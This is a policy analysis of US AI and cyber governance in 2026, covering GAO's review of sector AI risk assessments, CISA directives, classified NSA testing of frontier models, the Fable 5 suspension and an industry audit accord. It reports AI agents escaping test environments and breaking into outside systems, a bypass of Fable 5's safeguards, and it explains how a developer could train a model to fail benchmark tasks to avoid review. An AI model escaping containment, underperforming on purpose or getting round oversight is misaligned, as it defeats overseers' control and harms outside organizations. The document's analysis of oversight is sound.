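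The board lasted less than a year. On 20 January 2025 the acting secretary dismissed the members of every Homeland Security advisory committee, citing a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. In a letter published by the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2025), a senator called the move "brash and shortsighted" because no replacements were ready. The department formally abolished the board that March in its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025).

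The same notice abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which was probably the greater loss. The council had given companies and agencies a legal setting to discuss threats privately, without the open-meeting rules that apply to most advisory committees. Homeland Security introduced a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026. It lets CISA call meetings quickly and the agency's director add individual companies to a sector. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk center, said in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that it was still an open question whether ANCHOR-CI would work better than the old arrangements.

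### What the accountability office found

Executive Order 14110 gave the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector 90 days to assess its AI risks. GAO examined all 17 resulting assessments, which came from nine agencies and covered 16 sectors and one subsector, elections. It checked each for six steps it had drawn from federal guidance.

| Step | Assessments that completed it | What was missing |
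|---|---|---|
| Explain the method | 15 of 17 | Some details in the other two |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 of 17 | Nothing |
| Identify possible risks | 0 of 17 | Likelihood, in all but one |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 of 17 | A measure of both likelihood and harm |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 of 17 | The whole step, in one |
| Match those measures to particular risks | 0 of 17 | The whole step in ten, part of it in seven |

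None of the 17 assessments estimated both how likely an event was and how much harm it would do. Homeland Security had not asked for likelihoods in the template that most of the agencies followed, so the omission was largely the department's fault. The agencies also complained about the 90-day deadline and a lack of data.

GAO did not name the sectors behind particular findings because the information might be sensitive, so outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether the assessment for water was better than the one for banking. GAO checked the assessments for missing steps, so one with badly wrong estimates could still have passed.

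### Why a list needs likelihoods

Suppose a water utility has identified one risk in each of CISA's categories. The figures are hypothetical, and the last column shows the harm multiplied by its chance of occurring in a given year.

| Risk | Harm if it happens | Chance per year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder feeds false readings to the AI that doses chlorine | $10 million | 0.2% | $20,000 |
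| The AI chooses the wrong dose after a flood | $1 million | 5% | $50,000 |
| An AI-written email tricks an employee, and billing goes down | $400,000 | 30% | $120,000 |

A utility that knew only the harm would address the false readings first and the email last, but taking likelihood into account as well would reverse that order.

The utility can also use the likelihoods to decide which precautions are worth paying for. Suppose that it can halve the chance of any one of these events for $30,000 a year. Spending that on staff training and better login security would save an expected $60,000. Spending it on preventing flood errors would save $25,000, and on preventing false readings $10,000, both less than the precaution would cost. Without these figures an agency has no good way to match precautions to risks, and GAO found that the missing risk levels had contributed to the gaps in that step.

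CISA officials correctly told GAO that the technology was too new to provide much historical data, but a rough range can be enough. If the chance of the attack on the chlorine system were between 0.1% and 1%, the expected loss would be $10,000 to $100,000, and the email would still come first. The utility might protect the chlorine system first anyway, because poisoning a town is much worse than sending bills late, but it would at least know how much that choice cost.

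### Whether Homeland Security has met the recommendation

GAO recommended that Homeland Security quickly add the missing steps to its guidance and share the updated guidance with every agency responsible for a sector. The department agreed. It had already improved the template in August 2024, but the template still did not fully address likelihood, and the November framework addressed harm but not likelihood. The department promised further guidance by 31 March 2025.

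The recommendation was still open at GAO's latest update, and Homeland Security's new target is 31 March 2027, two years later than its first. The department explained in February 2026 that the White House had paused President Biden's infrastructure security policy in March 2025 to review it. The review's final guidance was not due until June 2026, and the department said it would then need more time to plan.

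The revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the requirement for yearly AI assessments days before the second round was due. A 2021 law still requires the agencies to assess risks to their sectors, but it does not set a yearly deadline for AI. If the department meets its new target, it will do so more than three years after the first assessments. Those assessments date from long before a downloadable model could take over a simulated company network by itself, as Kimi K3 did in the joint British and American tests.

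### CISA's advice on securing AI

CISA has done more by publishing security advice, often with the National Security Agency and foreign partners. The April 2024 guidelines built on earlier advice from the intelligence agencies of five allied countries, according to Hogan Lovells' *Security Snippets*. CISA's *Partner AI Publications* lists a Homeland Security study of attacks on AI systems.

In May 2025 CISA and its partners published advice on protecting the data used to train and operate AI systems. They recommended tracking where data comes from and using digital signatures to reveal tampering. For example, a power company that signed its meter readings would make it harder for an intruder to insert false ones undetected.

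That December, CISA and Australia's cyber agency led the writing of a guide to AI in operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes. The guide says operators should keep people responsible for safety and make sure the plant can run safely if the AI fails. A water utility could, for example, set a maximum chlorine dose that the AI cannot override and train staff to take over by hand. These ordinary engineering precautions would limit the damage from a cyberattack as well as from a bad model.

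The escapes of summer 2026 led CISA to advise AI developers too. In October, CISA, the National Security Agency and CAISSI, NIST's testing center, published guidance on keeping AI agents inside their test environments. CyberScoop called it the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject. The agencies told companies to monitor tests from outside the environment, search for notes agents might leave each other, and decide in advance when to shut a test down. They also encouraged companies to let independent auditors check their controls.

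The agencies warned companies not to rely only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. But Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told Congress that companies depended almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because there was too much data for people to read. The advice is sound, since one mistake could affect both the agent and its monitor, but following it is expensive and voluntary.

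CISA issued an alert for defenders on 30 November 2026. The agency had responded to "numerous incidents" in which attackers used AI toolkits against federal agencies, local governments and infrastructure, according to ThreatRoundup's *CISA* (2026). The toolkits relied on familiar techniques and flaws, but they worked faster and tried more targets at once. CISA therefore gave familiar advice, as Geller (2026) points out in *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks*. It recommended that organizations take unnecessary systems off the internet, fix the riskiest flaws first and use logins that resist phishing.

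That is good news for operators that already do these things, but many do not. A Verizon report, cited in a blog post by two CISA officials, found that in 2025 organizations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as under active attack, down from 38% a year earlier. The median repair took 43 days.

### The directive of June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 gave Homeland Security a larger task. Section 2(c), in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance to speed up the defense of civilian federal systems and expand services that support AI-enabled defensive tools. The directives and guidance were also meant to help others get such tools, including state and local authorities and "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". Where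 appropriate, this help could include access to covered frontier models, those with the strongest cyber abilities.

CISA dealt with the federal systems quickly. On 10 June it issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which combines and updates two earlier directives on repairing software flaws. Agencies now have to set their deadlines by four questions:

- Can anyone on the internet reach the affected system?
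- Are attackers already using the flaw?
- Can they automate the whole attack?
- Would it give them control of the system?

If all four answers are yes, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in. At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The directive ranks software flaws by likelihood as well as harm, which the sector assessments failed to do for AI risks.

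Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the deadlines. Tod Beardsley, who once ran CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline, and he expected three-day deadlines to be frequent.

Like CISA's earlier directives, this one binds only federal agencies, though CISA "strongly encouraged" state and local governments and infrastructure operators to adopt it, AFCEA reported. But FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, required its private suppliers to adopt matching rules by 7 December. A rural hospital that uses the same cloud service could benefit without doing anything, but only if the supplier fixes the flaw for all its customers, not just in a separate government version.

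### Whether the help reached small operators

There is much less evidence on the third purpose, getting AI tools to small operators. CISA was badly placed to provide them. According to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), CISA did not have early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview when other agencies did, and it never replaced its chief AI officer after she left in 2025. DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that the agency received full access only in June, about a week after Trump signed the order, and still lacked clear guidance from the White House.

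The most visible service, Gold Eagle, came from a different section of the order, 2(d), under which the Treasury leads and CISA assists. It is a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share software flaws, confirm them and coordinate repairs. The White House (2026) announced it on 14 July and said it was already receiving and ranking flaws from several industries. The announcement did not give the number of participants or repairs.

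Gold Eagle reaches water utilities mainly through WaterISAC, an organization that shares threat information within the sector. WaterISAC told members in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) that it was taking part and would pass on useful information, and that they could apply to join directly. The American Hospital Association sent hospitals a similar notice of the launch, *White House announces Gold Eagle initiative to improve cybersecurity for critical infrastructure*. Utilities and hospitals still have to install the repair after they learn of a flaw. In ClearanceJobs' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cyber Initiative to Counter Emerging Threats* (2026), a commentator named Krell warned that the clearinghouse would be "a faster funnel into the same clogged pipe" without money for repairs and direct technical help.

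Some hospitals and water systems have been offered direct help on a small scale. In October 2026 the White House announced Project Lifeline 250, which offers free cybersecurity assistance to hospitals in South Carolina. The project connects operators with support from industry and copies an earlier project for water systems in Texas (DiMolfetta, 2026, *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals*).

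The evidence that Gold Eagle helps community banks is weaker still. The Treasury leads it and already works closely with the financial industry, which should help. But Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026), written for financial companies, mostly explains what the clearinghouse is meant to do. A small bank that buys its software from a large supplier may benefit most from the supplier's repairs.

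An earlier program suggests that even free help spreads slowly. In June 2024 the Biden White House, Microsoft and Google began offering cybersecurity assistance to about 1,800 small and rural hospitals. About 350, or 19%, had used it by September, according to *Few rural hospitals are using free cybersecurity help, White House says* (Becker's Hospital Review). Roughly 18 months after the launch, more than 700 rural hospitals had joined Microsoft's part of the program, according to *More Than 700 Rural Hospitals Join Microsoft Cybersecurity Initiative* (Healthcare Facilities Today). Trump's order could not fairly be expected to have reached most small operators within six months, but an offer alone will clearly leave many of them out.

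Charities and companies have filled some of the gap. DEF CON Franklin, a civil-society project, is raising grants to pay security firms to protect rural water systems, though its founder said the federal government would ultimately have to step in (Geller, *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*, 2026). In September 2026 the nonprofit Center for Internet Security began a pilot with OpenAI to help state and local bodies find and rank their weaknesses (StateScoop, *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot*, 2026). These bodies had taken on more of their own defense after changes in federal support for the network through which they share threat information. Many local governments have fewer than five security employees (SC Media, *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot*, 2026), so a tool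 that finds more flaws could simply give them a longer list of repairs.

CISA would be the natural agency to organize this help nationally, but the White House left it out of public discussions of its new AI task force. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result. CISA has lost about a third of its staff since early 2025 and has begun a yearlong review of its services, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A utility that depends on one of those services may not learn until late 2027 whether the service will continue.

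## The 2026 order on classified cyber testing

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 requires CISA to issue security directives and establishes classified tests of how well AI models can hack. Section 3 gives the lead role in those tests to the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency. NIST, whose center had been testing frontier models since 2024, has only an advisory role.

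### What prompted the order

The order was mainly a response to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws. A bank can use a model like that to repair its software, and a criminal can use it to break in, so it matters a great deal who gets it first.

By early May, White House officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not block their release, and Trump chose that approach. The White House's cyber office was also working on a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them, but the signed order does not include that plan.

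Trump signed the order after weeks of delay, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days with a model, and the final text allows up to 30. The difference matters to developers because a 90-day wait could have taken up most of a leading model's time on the market. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5 in June and had a successor by September. The White House also needed the companies' cooperation. Its cyber office reportedly briefed leading developers before the order came out, and the White House asked their chief executives to attend the signing. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) takes this as a sign that officials saw early industry support as central to the plan.

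### The clearinghouse

If AI models find flaws faster than people can repair them, someone has to decide which to repair first. Section 2(d) assigns that task to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the Treasury had to form in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The White House announced the clearinghouse 12 days after the order's 30-day deadline.

Gold Eagle is meant to prevent duplicate reports of software flaws. If three AI companies scanned the same widely used free software library and each found the same ten flaws, the volunteers who maintain it would, without coordination, receive 30 reports and have to work out that 20 were duplicates.

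Gold Eagle's results are hard to judge because the White House gave no totals at the launch. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, though the program could help organizations decide what to fix first.

GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* points out that much depends on whether companies trust the system enough to share what they find. They have some reason to hesitate, because a central list of unrepaired flaws would be a valuable target for hackers. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), companies can also choose among several new state and private schemes for sharing flaws. If they split their reports among these, some of the duplication will return.

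### What section 3 sets up

Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until 1 August to carry out section 3, whose text is in the Federal Register.

They first had to build a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities". The order covers no other danger, so a model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside it.

They then had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides this after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War. President Biden's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations was public, and a company could work out before training whether it would cross it. The NSA's threshold is based on what a model can do, which is a more direct measure of the danger, but a developer cannot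 be sure whether a model meets it until the model has been built and tested.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", not 30 days before public release, as press accounts often say. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They might be power companies or banks that use the model to find their own weaknesses before criminals can. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

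Nothing in section 3 of the order may be read as authorizing a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Trump gave up little by including this clause because, as Just Security points out, he could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute. But the clause applies only to section 3, and the order leaves intact agencies' existing powers under other laws, one of which a department used ten days later.

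The order lists NIST's director only among the officials whom the lead agencies must consult about section 3 as a whole, not among the NSA director's named advisers on the threshold. Biden's October 2024 memorandum also put the NSA in charge of classified cyber tests, but it made NIST's center the government's main contact with developers. Trump's order names no office for that job.

### A model's path through the process

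Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March 2027 and hopes to release it in May. The dates are hypothetical.

| Date | What happens under the order | What the company may do instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The company asks whether its model is covered | Not ask |
| 1–10 March | The government runs the classified benchmark | Withhold the model |
| 11 March | The NSA's director decides that the model is covered | Ignore the decision, which creates no duty, though the order provides no appeal |
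| 11 March–10 April | The government tests the model under confidentiality rules | Refuse access, or allow fewer days |
| By 10 April | The testers report a serious weakness | Leave it unrepaired |
| 10 April | Trusted partners, chosen jointly, receive the model | Choose its own partners, or have none |
| 10 May | The public receives the model | Release it on any earlier date |

The order sets no time limit for the NSA's decision, so the ten days allowed here for the benchmark may be too few. A cautious company would have to ask for the decision well before it knew its release date.

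Formally, the company can leave at almost any point without a penalty. But it would lose the testers' useful warning about the weakness, and it would have to consider what else the government might do.

### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

In a July paper, the Congressional Research Service mentioned that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Commerce Department used export controls, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. These legal limits on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad are separate from Executive Order 14409 and from NIST's work, although NIST is part of the same department.

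Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive work, and Fable 5, which had filters that block dangerous cyber requests, went to the public. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the company received a directive to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

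The government had learned that Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. However, the account comes from the company with the most to lose, and the government's letter did not give details of its concern.

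Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. Anthropic reported that CAISI, as NIST's center was then called, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

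The US government and UK AISI were among those who tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, for thousands of hours in total. Although Anthropic had done roughly what the order calls for, the government restricted the model three days after its release.

OpenAI had a milder experience. On 26 June it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). It released the model more widely on 9 July.

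The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) come from very different political positions, but both call the nominally voluntary system a de facto licensing regime. They are right that a large developer can no longer freely refuse a request from the White House. But a licensing system normally has an application, a standard and a deadline, and Anthropic had none of these. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under Biden, called the arrangement "almost vibes-based" in remarks quoted by PYMNTS. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

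Both episodes happened before the agencies finished the framework, so they are weaker evidence about how it works now. But they show what a company has to weigh when it considers declining.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline, but would not disclose its contents or say when companies would start using it. The order classifies the benchmark, and the threshold is also classified, but the order does not classify the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the official, asked about this, replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

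The next day, officials went through the document with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish it "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

Most of what outsiders know comes from people who were briefed on those meetings and spoke to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers only closed, state-of-the-art models that pose a national security risk, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the government keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it and logs who does. Officials from several parts of the administration take part. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which lets officials test the safeguards customers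 will encounter but leaves less time to fix serious problems.

A month later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials had not let attendees at the August meeting scan or photograph the document, so companies were working largely from memory. The framework's first purpose is to help developers find out whether they are covered, yet one source summarized the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". Companies were also unsure whom to contact and who would review their models.

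The document was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed several things outsiders could not determine, including whether a participating developer may still share its model with foreign governments. This matters for UK AISI, which has tested American models before release since 2024.

### What secrecy protects

Classifying the benchmark makes good sense because a realistic test of hacking may use flaws that nobody has fixed yet, or methods the NSA itself uses, and publishing it would help attackers.

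Secrecy also stops developers from training their models on the test tasks. The usual worry with benchmarks is that such training will inflate a model's score, but here a developer that wants to avoid government review has a reason to lower it. Suppose the threshold for review is 50% and a model can solve 60% of the tasks. If the developer obtained a random third of the tasks and trained the model to fail them, the model's score would drop to 40% and it would avoid review while keeping nearly all its hacking ability.

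Because the threshold is secret, outsiders cannot check whether it is sensible. CAISI's published scores on the ExploitBench hacking test suggest how much the choice of threshold matters. If the NSA used that test, a threshold of 50% would have covered Mythos Preview but neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.8. A threshold of 40% would have covered GPT-5.5 as well, and 35% would have covered all three. The test includes only 41 software flaws, so the margin of error on a score can be as large as 15 points, and a model near the threshold could fall on either side by chance. The NSA may well have dealt with this by using a much larger test or repeated runs, but the public can't know. A company that gets an unwelcome result also can't easily tell whether a rival faced the same standard.

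NIST keeps the photographs in its face recognition tests secret but publishes the procedure, the rules for entrants and the scores. The NSA could similarly keep its tasks secret but publish how many there are, how it handles uncertainty and how often it revises the threshold. It might reasonably keep the threshold itself secret, to stop developers from aiming just below it.

Neither defense of secrecy applies to the framework, because its rules on confidentiality, access and the choice of partners contain no attack methods and nobody can train a model to beat them. Keeping the rules private mainly helps the companies that have already seen them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the document published and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A smaller company whose models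 were nearing the frontier would have to plan a release around rules it had never read. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that the public would not learn the criteria, the names of the trusted partners or the reasoning behind any result.

### One agency sets and applies the threshold

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that because the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, nobody outside the process can catch a mistake.

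The order is less clear on this than the objection implies. It gives the director the "determination" of the threshold, but a developer that asks about a particular model engages "the Federal Government". The director must also consult other officials, who might notice an error. But they work for the same president as the director, and the NSA probably has more hacking expertise than the rest of them combined, so they might not be able to tell if it chose poor tasks.

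The Federation wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These organizations, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do technical work for the government under long-term agreements. Many of their staff already have secure facilities and cybersecurity experience, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. An assessor would examine the evaluation, but the agencies would still make the final decision, similar to how FedRAMP approves cloud services.

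The Federation also proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners. At present, a utility that wants early access cannot find out how to qualify. This part would be easy to adopt because publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the tests.

Outside assessors would probably catch technical errors the NSA missed. They would be less useful against political pressure, because the Defense Department pays for much of their work and the NSA belongs to that department. They would also need time, and the order allows only 30 days for the whole examination of a covered model. They could save some time by reviewing the benchmark in advance and checking only disputed results afterward.

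### Gaps in coverage

Even a perfect threshold would not help with models that are never tested. According to the Congressional Research Service, the system could miss a danger if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short.

The framework's exclusion of open models is the clearest example of its narrow criteria. The exclusion is defensible for now because the best closed models are still better at hacking than open ones such as Kimi K3. But open models are improving quickly, and review before release is most valuable for them because nobody can recall them afterward.

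The 30 days allow a fuller test than the hurried one on Kimi K3, but testers will not find everything in that time. Fable 5 had been tested for weeks, and Amazon's researchers still found a way past its safeguards. Attackers can also keep looking for weaknesses as long as a model is available.

A review shortly before release also comes too late to prevent harm that a model causes during development, as happened in July when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios found that the framework has no process for reporting such events to the public. The European Union requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. Congress has not passed a comparable law or decided what counts as an incident and who should investigate one.

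## The 2026 accord and company auditors

President Trump met the heads of leading AI companies on 29 September 2026, after a summer in which several companies' models had broken into other organizations' systems. He and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which the companies check their own controls and hire outsiders to check them again. Trump did not ask Congress for a law on such break-ins, and the accord gives no task to NIST, the Department of Energy or Homeland Security.

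### What the companies promised

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. The White House now lists xAI under its parent company, SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with NIST's center, is not among the six companies.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the accord's text, which describes four layers of checks. First, each company sets up controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release. The controls cover areas such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into other systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. Third, an independent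 outsider assesses whether the controls work. Fourth, a committee of independent board members receives reports from all these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

A public company checks its accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of the board. The AI controls also apply during training, so they could catch a problem months before the government's classified cyber tests, which come shortly before release.

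*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that broke its promises could still face legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers and has often done so when firms ignored their own privacy policies. A company that advertised outside audits and never held any would run a similar risk. But the accord's promises are so general that a company would rarely break one outright.

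The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law later. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated the work as finished, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (The Hitavada, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg also described it as a start.

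The board committee could be the most valuable layer, because safety staff who report directly to independent directors are harder to ignore. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. But OpenAI's board already had a safety committee. Paul Christiano, who once led safety work at NIST's AI Safety Institute, joined it in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wanted outsiders to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The accord does little to help them do that, since none of its four layers includes publishing the auditor's report.

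### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main regulator of American financial markets. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The vice president and the secretaries of defense and the treasury are also members, and Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice are outside advisers. Riley's list includes nobody from NIST, the Department of Energy or Homeland Security.

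The charter directs the Force to plan for AI-enabled threats while preventing "overregulation and regulatory capture", where capture means companies bending regulation to their own advantage. The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on how the government handles disclosures of security breaches. It will also recommend how agencies can respond better under their existing powers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force adopted the charter on 15 October and commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

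Earlier that week, the Force had told AI companies to report any rogue behavior by their models and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force issued the instruction because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. The Force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late reports or inadequate fixes. Congress has given them no power to fine a company that fails to report, but the government can apply pressure in other ways. In June, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic.

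Companies also need to know which events to report. An agent's failed attempt to open a blocked website may be worth logging, but thousands of such reports would make the serious ones hard to find. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael is building the reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. CISA would have been a natural choice to run it, since it already takes reports of cyberattacks. Clayton and the National Cyber Director run a separate working group on the accord.

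### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the Force met the six companies and the White House published a schedule. The table follows the schedule as given in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
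| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), wrote that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The dates help because outsiders can ask in January whether a company has hired its auditor. But Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. No date has been set for finishing an audit.

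The companies will apparently write the minimum standards themselves. The White House calls them "internal" standards, so there could be six different minimums. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, but the schedule sets no date for them. If the Force's 120 days run from 15 October, its report is due on 12 February 2027, so the companies will have set their standards before the government says which risks it considers most serious.

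NIST, the Department of Energy and Homeland Security have no announced part in this work, but they could still influence it. At least four of the signatories have testing agreements with NIST's center, and a company could adopt the October guidance on containing AI agents, which the center wrote with CISA and the National Security Agency. Auditors would then judge the company against government advice, even though the government hadn't ordered the company to follow it. The Department of Energy has less opportunity to influence the work, because the accord's examples of risks include biological and chemical threats but not nuclear ones.

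### What an auditor does

An auditor checks whether a company follows a control, such as a rule that two people must approve any copying of a model's weights. The auditor needs a written standard for that control, whereas an evaluator can start testing a model with just a set of tasks.

The accord allows each company to use an "auditor or evaluator". Either one performs an audit, because it has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended" (quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026), and the company decides what the controls are intended to do.

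Take limits on an agent's internet access. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without authorization, according to Mascellino. Suppose a company's standard is that it "restricts internet access during testing". An auditor could hardly fail the company, because almost any restriction would satisfy that. A more useful standard would have several parts, each of which the auditor could check:

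| Requirement | What the auditor needs | A failure this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may contact only approved addresses | The approved list, the network settings and a history of changes | An engineer opened the network for one test and never closed it |
| The network records every attempt to connect | Logs stored where agents cannot alter them | Several hours of missing records |
| A named manager approves each exception | Signed approvals to compare with the settings | An exception that nobody approved |
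| Staff investigate unapproved connections within 24 hours | Alerts and case notes with times | An alert that waited two weeks |
| The rules cover every test | A complete list of tests from a separate source, such as bills for computing time | A team that ran tests outside the usual system |

The complete list of tests is especially important because an auditor who sees only the tests a team chose to record can't find the others.

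Auditors often check a sample. Suppose the company ran 20,000 tests in three months, and the auditor picks 60 at random and finds that the block was working in all of them. At the 95% confidence level, nearly 5% of the tests, or almost 1,000, could still have run without it. To show that no more than about 20 ran without it, the auditor would need to check roughly 2,800. A 5% failure rate might be tolerable for expense claims, but one escaped agent can do serious damage. Network settings are digital, so a program could check all 20,000 tests if the company gave the auditor access to the records.

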